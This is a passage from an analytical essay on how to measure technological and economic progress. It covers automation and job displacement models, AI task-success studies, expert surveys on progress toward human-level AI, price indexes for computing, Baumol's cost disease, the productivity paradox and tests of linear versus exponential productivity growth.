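Hanson's claim also changes if we count workers instead of jobs. A reader objected that the rate of displacement is rising early in the curve, so the number of displaced jobs should grow quadratically. A reply in the comments said that workers move to the remaining jobs, so the percentage of workers displaced each year should stay fairly constant in the middle of the distribution. But the formula gives a rising percentage. If displaced workers spread evenly over the remaining jobs and σ is 10 doublings, about 1.4 per cent of workers lose their jobs each year when computers do 16 per cent of the original jobs, 4 per cent when they do half, and 7.6 per cent when they do 84 per cent. Each lost job displaces more people as more workers crowd into the jobs that remain. Only the Pareto distribution keeps the percentage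 constant.

Automating a task may not eliminate the job. Hanson had used bank tellers as an example of displacement, but a reader pointed out that the number of tellers did not fall as banks installed cash machines. Hanson agreed that he needed a different example.

### The record of automation

As his main evidence, Hanson (2015) argues in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement "held pretty steady". He infers that jobs are spread rather evenly in the computing power they need. But he says in the same article that he would like to see a time series of the rate at which automation displaced jobs, so he had none. Because he infers the even spread from the steady rate, the spread is not an independent reason to expect the rate to stay steady.

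Hanson later looked for better data with Keller Scholl. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) analysed 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 US job types were between 1999 and 2019. The job features that best predicted automation, such as a pace set by the speed of equipment, did not change over the period. Changes in automation also didn't predict changes in pay or employment. In a May 2025 update to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that five more years of data had changed the results little.

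This counts against a sudden acceleration up to the early 2020s, but it also fits poorly with steady progress, because the average reported level of automation did not rise significantly in 20 years. Hanson and Scholl acknowledge in Overcoming Bias' *Automation* that the experts' standards may have drifted, in which case automation may have increased greatly. A job that seemed highly automated in 1999 might seem only moderately automated in 2019, just as the same computer seems slower every year. Such ratings are therefore better for comparing jobs in the same year than for measuring a trend.

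Employment records avoid the problem of drifting ratings, though they measure something broader than automation. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured changes in the mix of US occupations and found that 1990–2017, when computing power grew enormously, was less disruptive than any earlier period since 1880. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics likewise found little sign that job losses were generally accelerating in occupations that writers on automation often cite as examples.

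The pace may have picked up since then. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, report that retail sales employment fell by 25 per cent in a decade, while the share of jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics has risen by more than half since 2010. They leave open whether the faster change after the pandemic will last.

AI capabilities have changed much faster than employment. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. An output counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. For tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over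 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

Mertens and colleagues used their data to choose between two patterns that correspond closely to a narrow and a wide σ. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually on short and long tasks alike. They found a rising tide, in which success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year, although the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months.

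We can roughly estimate σ from these figures. Korinek and Suh cite research showing that the computing used to train leading AI systems doubled about every six months over the previous decade. At two doublings a year, a gain of 9 points a year is about 4.5 points per doubling, which, at success rates around 65 per cent, corresponds to a σ of about 8 doublings. The estimate ignores better algorithms, and including them would make σ larger. Hanson may therefore be right that tasks vary widely in their requirements, which makes progress gradual relative to hardware growth. But progress can still be fast in calendar time, because when computing doubles every six months, 8 doublings take only four years, the same time as 2 doublings at the traditional pace of one every two years.

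Mertens and colleagues stress that they measured what AI can do rather than what employers use it for. They gave the models all the information each task required, and they included only tasks for which a language model could plausibly cut the time needed by at least 10 per cent. They project success rates between 88 and 97 per cent by 2030 if progress continues at its recent pace, which they regard as the fast end of what to expect.

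### When tasks differ in value

The total value of the tasks in the ten-doublings case grew linearly, grew exponentially or levelled off, depending on how much each task was worth. In general, if the first task is worth one unit and each new task is worth r times as much as the one before, the total value after n tasks is

V = 1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1) = (r^n − 1) / (r − 1)

or simply n if r = 1. For any r above 1 the total eventually grows exponentially, and for any r below 1 it never exceeds 1/(1 − r).

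| Value of each task relative to the last | After 10 tasks (20 years) | After 20 tasks (40 years) | After 40 tasks (80 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| r = 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| r = 1.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 443 |

Every row has the same number of tasks, but small differences in r eventually lead to very different histories. After three tasks, though, the totals are 2.71, 3 and 3.31, so anyone whose estimates of value are off by 10 per cent can't tell the three cases apart.

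A small increase in value from each task to the next is enough to turn linear progress into exponential progress. If r = 1.1, each doubling of computing power adds a task worth 1.1 times the previous one, so total value grows roughly as computing power to the power of 0.14. Returns diminish severely, but because computing power doubles every two years, total value still ends up doubling about every 15 years.

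Nobody has a good estimate of r for the economy, and it could plausibly be above or below 1. If difficult jobs are usually more valuable, as the reader of Hanson's post suggested, computers reach the valuable jobs last and r is above 1. But employers gain most by automating expensive work first. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, assume that newly automated tasks are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. If those costs reflect the tasks' value and wages elsewhere stay the same, r is below 1. However, wages may rise in the work that remains, which would make later tasks more valuable than they first appeared.

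Adding up the values may itself be a mistake, because tasks often depend on one another. Suppose a firm's product takes ten steps, each needing an hour of human work, and machines do automated steps instantly and for free. When machines do k of the steps, each product takes 10 − k hours of human work, so output per hour worked is 10/(10 − k) times the original level. Automating the first step raises output per hour by 11 per cent. Automating the ninth doubles it, from 5 times the original level to 10. Each of these identical steps adds one to the count, but automating a step is worth far more when machines already do most of the others.

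In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the steps that humans still do "weak links". He notes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desktops as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. He therefore expects faster economic growth only when machines can do the vast majority of these steps. If he is right, the number of automated tasks could rise at a steady rate while economic gains stay modest for decades and then become very large.

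### Splitting and merging tasks

The number of tasks on a list depends on how the work is divided. Korinek and Suh give the example of "teach theories, principles, and methods of economics", a single O*NET task that includes planning the course, recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions and grading problem sets. If a computer becomes able to do the grading, a count of these smaller tasks rises by one, but a count based on O*NET does not change.

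New tasks raise the same difficulty. At O*NET's level of detail, technology keeps creating them, a recent example being writing prompts for AI systems. Korinek and Suh argue that such work only recombines smaller tasks people have long done, such as defining a goal, reading a text and evaluating it. The total number of tasks is therefore growing on a list like O*NET's but fixed on a list of these smaller tasks. If people invent tasks faster than machines take them over, the automated share can fall on the first list while rising on the second.

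Splitting tasks can produce almost any shape of growth. If the second of the ten tasks is split into two parts, the third into four and so on, the count after 20 years is 1,023 instead of 10. Assigning values that double from task to task gives the same numbers, but here only the list has changed. Merging tasks has the opposite effect. A count has a true zero and a natural unit only once the list is fixed, and whoever fixes it can determine the shape of the curve, perhaps without meaning to.

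Weighting tasks by working time removes much of this freedom, because splitting an eight-hour task into two four-hour tasks leaves the total at eight hours. The weights need to come from a single date, though, because the hours spent on a task may shrink as computers take over parts of it. A task that nobody did before computers, such as simulating the atmosphere dozens of times a day, has no original hours and gets no weight, so the measure shows only how much of the old work computers have taken over.

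The count also depends on the standard for calling a task "done". Across all the models that Mertens and colleagues tested, 60 per cent of outputs were at least minimally acceptable without edits, about 50 per cent matched or exceeded the work of an average worker, and 27 per cent were better. A count at the lowest standard is more than twice as high as one at the highest, and it will approach its ceiling sooner.

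### Milestones of history

Lists of historical milestones have the same problem on a longer timescale. Kurzweil's chart of milestones, in which the gaps between events shrink towards the present, treats each event as one unit of change. Agriculture counts as one milestone, although it took many inventions in many places over thousands of years. If a list has separate entries for the computer, the personal computer and the World Wide Web, the latest gaps are a few decades or less. Merging these into one entry for digital computing would remove much of the recent acceleration, and splitting agriculture into irrigation, ploughing and animal breeding would add events to the distant past.

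Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of milestones by different people to show that the pattern didn't depend on one person's choices. Combining lists helps if they err in different ways, but they may all include too many recent events. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had earlier combined thirteen such lists, also objects to the exponential curve. He assumed that every milestone was equally important and used the time between milestones to measure the pace of change. An exponential and a logistic curve (an S-curve) could both describe the data, but he preferred the logistic, on which the pace of change had already peaked and would decline.

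The choice between the two curves depends mostly on what happens after the last milestone, which the lists don't cover. Forecasts from such short lists can still be very precise. In 1983 the astronomer Gerald Hawkins identified a handful of "mindsteps", including writing, printing and the computer, that had changed how people saw the world. He derived an equation that put the next ones in 2021, 2045 and 2051. With so few events, adding or removing one could change the equation and every date it gives.

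Jonathan Huebner (2005) got the opposite result from Kurzweil's by dividing by population. He took about 7,200 innovations from a reference book on the history of science and technology and calculated how many occurred each year per person worldwide. The rate peaked in 1873 and then declined. Part of the difference comes from world population, which grew more than fourfold between 1873 and 2005, so the number of innovations a year could have quadrupled while the number per person fell.

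Huebner's figures measure how inventive people are on average, and Kurzweil's measure how often important things happen. Dividing by population is unsuitable for measuring how quickly technology is changing daily life, because an invention can benefit everyone however many people there are. Huebner's count still depends on the editors of one book, who may not yet have recognised which recent innovations are important. Such omissions would make recent progress look slower, whereas including too many recent milestones would make it look faster.

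### Asking experts how far they have come

One can measure progress towards a goal without a list of tasks. In 2012, Hanson began asking experienced AI researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their own field had covered in 20 years (*AI Progress Estimate*). He sensibly asked them to judge the field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it around its successes.

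Hanson estimated 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration, and the other researchers he asked at the same conference roughly agreed. A field that covers 5 to 10 per cent of the distance every 20 years would take 200 to 400 years to cover all of it. The later answers, listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), ranged from less than 0.5 per cent for making AI explanations understandable to 20 per cent for language processing. Two experts thought that computers had already reached human level 20 years earlier in constraint satisfaction, which means finding solutions that meet a set of conditions.

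Hanson prefers this question to asking for a date. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he notes that the dates people give change with the wording of the question, and that people are overconfident about things that are abstract and far away. Researchers have seen the past progress in their own field, but they still have to imagine the remaining distance, which is just as abstract as a date.

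The answers also depend heavily on who gives them. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), by AI Impacts, compares Hanson's informal sample of about 15 experts with a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers that used nearly the same question. AI Impacts extended each answer in a straight line to estimate the years remaining from 2020.

| Who answered | Median years from 2020 to human level |
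|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, 2012–2017 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 86 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field | 24 |

Only eight people in the 2016 survey had spent at least 20 years in their field, so the figure of 142 is unreliable. The pattern still makes sense if most of the progress was recent, because newcomers would have seen only the fast period, while people with longer careers would have averaged it with the slower years before. In the same survey, 67 per cent of respondents said progress in their field was speeding up. Extrapolating in a straight line from 20 years of accelerating progress gives a date that is too late.

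Carl Shulman, in an argument that Mark Xu wrote up from interviews with him, objects that the method leaves out the growth of inputs. He gives the example of a dollar that grows by 10 per cent a year and takes about 241 years to reach $10 billion. It reaches a tenth of that goal, $1 billion, after about 217 years, and multiplying that time by ten gives an estimate of more than 2,000 years. On a logarithmic scale, a tenth of the way is $10, which the money reaches after about 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives the right answer.

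Over Hanson's 20-year period, the computing power available to AI researchers grew by a factor of perhaps 1,000. Extending their progress in a straight line for 372 years therefore means assuming that computing keeps growing as before. Shulman assumes that spending on the largest AI system grows with the world economy, at 3.5 per cent a year, and that the cost of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years. After 372 years, the largest system would use about 10^53 times as much computing as in 2020. That is far more than evolution needed to produce human intelligence, and physical limits would stop the growth long before then.

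Shulman concludes that the experts' fractions can't be equal steps on a logarithmic scale of computing. He expects the last few tenfold increases in computing to bring more progress than the earlier ones. He notes that chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 per cent of evolution's timespan, but few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was 99 per cent of the way to human level. His argument is a strong objection to reading "5 per cent in 20 years" as a forecast of centuries. The objection is weaker if the main obstacle is scientific understanding and not hardware, as Paul Allen argued. Hanson can't easily use that defence, because he has suggested that better hardware lets researchers find better algorithms.

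Later progress in language supports Shulman. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Kautz told Hanson that his field had gone 10 per cent of the way to human-level language ability in 20 years, and had noticeably sped up in the last five. Extending that estimate in a straight line puts human-level ability near the end of the 22nd century. Less than ten years later, the models that Mertens and colleagues tested matched or exceeded an average worker on about half of the text-based tasks they attempted. Progress was clearly much faster than the straight line predicted, although success on these tasks is not the same as full human-level language ability.

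Kautz's mention of acceleration was more useful than his estimate of 10 per cent. Anyone who uses such an estimate should ask how much funding, computing power and the number of researchers grew over the same period, and whether they will keep growing.

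## Measuring value: prices, spending shares and national income

An unweighted count of tasks treats trivial and important tasks alike. Economic statistics weight goods and services using prices and spending, so they can add computers to haircuts and bread. Progress in computing looks much smaller on this measure. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* compares the first logic chip of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors, with the Pentium 4 of 2000, which had 42 million. The number of transistors grew by 34 per cent a year (continuously compounded), while productivity in the US economy grew roughly a hundredth as fast.

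### How a cheaper computer becomes growth

If a shop's $1,000 computer is twice as fast as the $1,000 computer it sold last year, computing has become cheaper even though the computer's price hasn't changed. Statisticians allow for this with a quality-adjusted price index. The usual method, hedonic regression, uses the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for features such as speed and memory. If the estimates imply that a machine as good as this year's would have cost $1,430 last year, the index falls by 30 per cent. The US national accounts have used such an index for computers since 1986, according to *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure Up to the Great Inventions* (Gordon, 2000). That index fell about 1,700-fold between 1961 and 1999.

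The gain in real income depends on how much people spend on computing:

growth in real income ≈ computing's share of spending × rate of fall in its price

Suppose that computing takes 2 per cent of spending and its price falls by 30 per cent a year, while other prices stay the same. Last year's purchases now cost 0.6 per cent less in total. But the same spending on computing buys 43 per cent more of it, which suggests a gain of 0.86 per cent. Using the continuous rate of fall, –ln(0.7) or about 36 per cent a year, avoids choosing between the two figures and gives a gain of about 0.7 per cent a year.

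What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers shift towards something as it gets cheaper. If the elasticity is 1, they buy just enough extra computing to keep its share of spending constant. If it is below 1, the share shrinks, and if it is above 1, the share grows. Let s be computing's share of spending, p its price relative to the first year and σ the elasticity. Then

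s / (1 − s) = (0.02 / 0.98) × p^(1−σ)

After ten years p is 0.028, a fall of 97 per cent.

| Elasticity | Share of spending after 10 years | Points added to growth: start | After 10 years | After 20 years | Total gain in income over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 10.8% | 0.7 | 3.9 | 15 | 185% |

The same exponential fall in price can therefore produce fading, steady or rising growth, depending on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, real income rises by at most about 4 per cent in total, even if computing eventually costs nothing. With an elasticity of 1.5, growth speeds up for decades, but computing can't add more than 36 percentage points to annual growth, because its share of spending can't exceed 100 per cent.

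Measured growth also depends on how statisticians weight the index. Before 1996, the US accounts valued each year's purchases at the prices of a fixed base year. In the example with an elasticity of 1, people buy 35 times as much computing after ten years. At first-year prices, computing would then make up 42 per cent of measured output, and output would grow by about 18 per cent the next year. Since 1996, the accounts have used chain weights, which update the prices regularly. With these weights, growth is 0.7 per cent. Reported exponential growth in "real output" could therefore result entirely from using old prices.

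### Pricing computation and light

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measured the price of computing directly, by estimating the price of a standard set of calculations on each of 253 devices, from early calculators to personal computers. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Allowing for inflation, computing had become about two trillion times cheaper by 2006. Mechanical calculators contributed perhaps a factor of ten before the Second World War. From 1945, performance per dollar improved by an average of 45 per cent a year.

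Between 1969 and the mid-2000s, the official price index for computers halved every three to four years, while Nordhaus's index halved about every 1.4 years. If computing takes 2 per cent of spending, the official rate adds about 0.4 points a year to growth and Nordhaus's rate adds about 1 point. Nordhaus suggests two reasons for the gap: the official index follows the prices of components, such as memory, instead of the cost of a calculation, and computers do much more than calculate. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor, and the price of everything else in it was falling more slowly.

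Nordhaus's index isn't a measure of value either, because it treats a unit of computing as worth the same in every use. An ideal index would weight each task by what people spend on it, but the data don't exist. Most benchmarks give every task equal weight. One SPEC test included calculations from quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics, which few households run. The choice of tasks affects the measured rate of improvement even over a short period. When Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 machines in 1998–99, performance per dollar improved by 38 per cent a year on one and 24 per cent on the other, and nobody could explain the difference.

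Nordhaus had found a larger error in official prices in a 1990s study of lighting. Light has a physical unit, so he could compare the price of light with the prices of the candles, fuels and lamps that provide it. In 1800 an average worker had to work for more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour and a quarter. By 1992 it took less than half a second. Conventional price indexes missed most of this fall because they tracked the price of fuel rather than the amount of light it gave. Over two centuries they overstated the rise in the price of light about a thousandfold. Official statistics can therefore miss exponential progress almost completely. But lighting now takes such a small share of most budgets that halving its price again would add very little to people's incomes.

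### How buyers responded to cheaper computing

Computing's share of the economy first grew and later shrank. According to Nordhaus, computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 per cent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 per cent in 2000. He assumes that each type of capital contributes to economic welfare roughly in proportion to its share of the capital stock. On that basis, the same rate of improvement in computing added about 23 times as much to welfare in 2000 as in 1945, which helps explain why fast progress in computing mattered little to the wider economy until late in the twentieth century.

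Gordon estimated that buyers' response to falling computing prices weakened over time. If demand didn't change for other reasons, a 1 per cent fall in price raised the quantity of computing bought by 1.96 per cent in 1972–87, 1.19 per cent in 1987–95 and 1.11 per cent in 1995–99. When a product takes a small share of spending, this percentage response is almost the same as the elasticity of substitution.

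Since 2000 the elasticity seems to have dropped below 1. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share of US private business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. Firms use vastly more computing than they did in 2000 but pay a smaller share of income for it, which Jones and Tonetti take as evidence of the lower elasticity. The statistics date from 2024, so they don't reflect later spending on AI.

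But the decline is gradual. If the price of computing kept falling by a little under 20 per cent a year, a drop from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent over about 25 years implies an elasticity of about 0.9. A slower fall in price, such as Coyle and Hampton measured after 2005, would imply a somewhat lower elasticity. In the example with a 2 per cent share, an elasticity of 0.9 would reduce computing's contribution from 0.7 to 0.5 points in ten years, which is much closer to steady growth than to the fading case in the table.

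### Gordon on diminishing returns

Gordon argues that the response was weaker because computing power grows exponentially while people's time does not grow. His computer in 2000 had 100 times the memory of the one he bought in 1983 and ran 60 times as fast. By the hedonic index, it represented almost 30 times as much capital. But he could not type or think any faster, and his productivity had "hardly budged".

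He illustrated this with word processing. The first big gain came when people no longer had to retype a page to correct it, and the second when they could insert text and let the program rearrange the rest. Seeing the finished layout on screen helped less, and he could not see what the latest version of Microsoft Word added. He drew the benefit as a curve that flattens as computers get faster, and concluded that computers had probably made their greatest contributions a decade or more earlier.

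The argument is convincing for a single use, but the curve for word processing is a conjecture, not based on measurements, and a new use starts a new curve. In 2000 Gordon could not have accounted for smartphones or for the AI systems that now write much of the text people once typed. He did consider whether the internet had restarted the process. He reasoned that if it had, purchases of computing should have grown faster relative to the fall in price after 1995, and they did not. This is reasonable evidence about the first few years of the web, but weak evidence about the decades that followed.

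Gordon, following the economist Jack Triplett, also points out that people who list new products often confuse the number of products with a growth rate. US output in 2000 was more than 40 times as large as in 1880, so the same percentage growth in 2000 required far more new products, or much more valuable ones, than it did in the decade that produced the telephone and the phonograph.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

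The fading case is an example of Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to take a shrinking share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly, including many services, take a growing one. Suppose people start by spending half their income on manufactured goods and half on services, and always buy the same quantity of one relative to the other. Productivity grows by 4 per cent a year in manufacturing and not at all in services. Total output grows by 2 per cent a year at first. After 35 years, manufacturing accounts for only 20 per cent of spending and growth has fallen to 0.8 per cent. After 70 years, growth is 0.2 per cent, even though manufacturing productivity is still growing by 4 per cent a year.

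Dominic Coey (2025) warns that such slow growth need not mean little has changed, because cost disease can hold back total output while living standards rise a great deal. In the example, output eventually almost doubles and manufactured goods become nearly free. Coey thinks it is more useful to ask how much productivity will rise in each sector.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's idea to automation. They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve. Later models turn this into the weak links that Charles Jones describes. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* gives a simplified version of a 2025 model by Benjamin Jones, in which

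productivity = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / λ)

Here ρ is the fraction of research tasks that only people can do, and λ is how many times more productive machines are than people at the rest. The earlier example of a product made in ten steps follows the same formula with λ infinite, because the machines worked instantly. As λ rises, most of the gain comes early. If ρ is one half, machines that are 10 times as productive as people raise overall productivity 1.8-fold, and even infinitely productive ones only double it. So if only λ grows, even exponentially, the gains get smaller and smaller.

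In a May 2026 talk, Charles Jones said that an infinite amount of software would make the United States only 2 per cent richer, because software makes up 2 per cent of GDP. (The ceiling of 4 per cent in the earlier example is higher because it includes the money people no longer have to spend on computing.) But this calculation assumes that software will continue to do only what it does now. Windows on Theory estimates that cognitive work accounts for at least 30 per cent of GDP. On the same reasoning, automating all of it would raise GDP by more than 40 per cent, or about 3.5 per cent a year if the automation took a decade.

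Jones and Tonetti's history of the US economy shows how much new uses matter. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so the gains from improving machines at a fixed set of tasks soon fade. Firms switch a task to machines when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. New uses may also explain why computing's share of income has fallen so slowly. Buyers may respond weakly to falling prices within each use but keep finding new uses.

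The 87 per cent is a rough figure. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement", and they describe the March 2026 draft as preliminary. Their elasticity of substitution between tasks has better support. Most studies put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. These estimates should be upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, since they include the effect of firms automating more tasks when machines get cheaper.

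The model's forecasts vary widely with the pace of automation. If automation broadly continues its historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but the scenario shows that weak links delay an acceleration without necessarily preventing it. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow, with growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in their fastest scenario. They disagree mainly about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, which a record of falling computer prices can't settle.

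### Solow's productivity paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Reed College's *Case of the Day*, productivity growth in the United States and other rich countries slowed after about 1973 and stayed slow for two decades, while businesses bought more and more computers. Economists have offered several explanations.

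The simplest explanation is that computers were a small part of the capital stock, so even very fast improvement could add little to the total. Nordhaus's figures support this for the early decades, but the explanation became less convincing as computers' share grew.

Paul David argued in 1990 that computers would eventually raise productivity. Electric motors had also taken decades to raise productivity in US manufacturing, which they did only in the 1920s. When productivity growth picked up after 1995, many people thought David had been right. Gordon disagreed with the comparison because early electric motors were expensive and worked poorly, whereas businesses had used reliable computers since the 1950s, and airlines, banks and insurers had gained their main benefits early.

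Computers may also have helped some firms at the expense of others. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that firms earned a gross return of more than 50 per cent a year on computers, compared with 15 to 20 per cent on other investments. Gordon suggested that part of this return came from taking customers from rivals. Bookshops, for example, had to build expensive websites to compete with Amazon, without necessarily selling more books in total. Such spending can be profitable for each firm and still add little to national output.

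By 2000 Solow himself considered the paradox obsolete, but Gordon thought it still held for most of the economy. After removing the temporary effect of the boom, he found faster growth in total factor productivity only in durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers and made up 12 per cent of the private economy. Trend growth had slowed in the other 88 per cent.

Later evidence weakened this finding. In 2003 Triplett and Barry Bosworth reported that productivity growth had sped up in many US service industries after 1995, and they declared Baumol's disease cured. Computers did eventually show up in the productivity statistics, but growth slowed again from about 2004. Economists still disagree about how much of that slowdown reflects diminishing returns.

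### Free goods and new goods

The statistics may also have missed some of what computers contribute. National income counts what people pay, so even a very useful product adds almost nothing directly if it is free. If people stop buying road maps because their phones give them directions, spending on maps falls even though people are better informed. In a 2019 study, Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various online services. The median answer for going a year without search engines was $17,530.

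That figure is much larger than anything national income records for search engines, but the two aren't comparable. People would also demand huge sums to go without running water, and the accounts record only their water bills. The gap between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay is called consumer surplus, and official statistics have always left it out. Gordon proposes asking people in Houston whether they would rather give up the internet or air conditioning. If the great inventions of the past created even more surplus than computers did, leaving it out makes recent growth look better relative to earlier growth.

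Gordon has another reason to doubt that bad measurement explains the paradox. Many of the heaviest users of computers, such as wholesalers and business services, sell mainly to other firms. If official figures understate what they produce, their customers should appear to produce more from the same recorded inputs. He found no sign of this outside durable manufacturing. The argument doesn't cover free services that people use at home. Chad Syverson addressed those in 2017. He calculated that the productivity slowdown after 2004 had reduced US output by trillions of dollars a year, far more than most estimates of the value missing from official figures.

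New products are even harder to measure. A price index can follow a product only once it is on sale. In principle, statisticians should set its earlier price at the lowest level at which nobody would have bought it, and count the fall from there to its first sale price as part of the gain. They rarely have the data to estimate that earlier price. Nordhaus notes that nobody could have bought today's mix of computing tasks a century ago at any price, so his index, despite its two-trillion-fold fall, probably understates how much cheaper computing has become.

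### From income to welfare

An extra $1,000 a year means more to someone who earns $10,000 than to someone who earns $100,000. The simplest way to express this is to assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income:

welfare = a + b × log₂(income)

Each doubling of income then adds the same amount, b, to welfare. If income grows by 2 per cent a year, it doubles every 35 years, so welfare grows linearly, by b over each such period. As with Claasen's law, "twice the welfare" has no meaning on this scale.

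The logarithm is the η = 1 case of a family of curves relating welfare to income, in which the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 / income^η. For any η, each doubling of income adds 2^(1−η) times as much welfare as the doubling before.

| η | Welfare from each doubling, relative to the last | Welfare when income grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | grows exponentially |
| 1 | 1 | grows linearly |
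| 1.26 | 0.84 | approaches a ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | approaches a ceiling sooner |

The main evidence for the logarithm comes from surveys of how satisfied people are with their lives. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) found that satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, both between rich and poor people in the same country and between rich and poor countries. Matthew Killingsworth (2021) found a similar pattern in how people felt from moment to moment, using about 1.7 million reports from employed adults in the United States. The relationship continued well above $75,000 a year, the level at which earlier research had found that extra income stopped improving daily mood.

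Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell (2008) estimated η at 1.26 from several large surveys. At that value, the sixth doubling of income adds only about 40 per cent as much welfare as the first. But their estimate, like the logarithmic fits, depends on treating every step on a satisfaction scale as equal. If the step from 8 to 9 is a larger improvement than the step from 4 to 5, the true η is lower. The surveys are good evidence that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, but much weaker evidence that each doubling matters equally. The scale also stops at 10. If people rate their lives at 7 and each doubling adds half a point, they reach the top after six doublings, or about 210 years at 2 per cent growth.

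Comparing people at a single time may also be a poor guide to the effects of growth over time. In 1974 Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen as the country got richer. One explanation is that people judge their income against that of others, so they gain less when everyone's income rises together. Stevenson and Wolfers found that satisfaction had risen with income in many other countries, though they accepted the United States was an exception. If Easterlin is right, exponential growth in income may produce hardly any growth in reported happiness.

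A logarithmic measure also depends on who receives the extra income. Suppose one person earns $10,000 and another $100,000, and their combined income rises by $10,000. If the richer person gets the money, that person's income rises by 10 per cent. If the poorer person gets it, their income doubles, and the total gain in welfare is about seven times as large. National income, the sum of the two, grows by 9 per cent in both cases.

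## Testing a series: is productivity growth exponential or linear?

Much of the long-run growth in income per head comes from rising total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured capital and labour don't account for. Since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, most models of economic growth have assumed that TFP grows exponentially. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that it grows linearly. The dispute over his claim shows how small choices in a test can change whether a series looks exponential or linear.

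### Two models of productivity

Economists calculate TFP from output (Y), capital (K) and hours worked (L). With the weights Philippon uses for most of his data, the formula is

TFP = Y / (K^0.3 × L^0.7)

Suppose a country's output rises by 50 per cent while its capital rises by 60 per cent and its hours worked by 10 per cent. The extra capital and hours account for a 23 per cent rise in output, so TFP rises by 22 per cent (1.50 / 1.23).

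With A₀ as the starting level of TFP, g as its growth rate and b as its yearly increase, the two models are

exponential: A(t) = A₀ × e^(gt)

linear: A(t) = A₀ + b × t

If US TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was growth of 2.5 per cent at first, 1.25 per cent after 40 years, when TFP had reached 2, and 1 per cent after 60 years. If growth is linear, this decline in the percentage rate needs no separate explanation, but economists who expected a constant rate saw a slowdown and looked for its causes.

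### How long to wait

Over a few years the two models give almost the same numbers. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, calculate roughly how long it takes to tell them apart. Suppose that TFP starts at 1, that everyone knows its initial growth rate g, and that each year's measurement has a random error with standard deviation σ. The gap between the two predictions reaches two standard deviations when

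e^x − 1 − x = 2σ, where x = g × t

If σ is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.02. For small x the left-hand side is about x²/2, which gives x ≈ 0.2, and the exact solution is 0.194. If TFP grows at 2 per cent a year, x reaches 0.194 after 9.7 years.

| Years | Exponential | Linear | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.105 | 1.100 | 0.5 |
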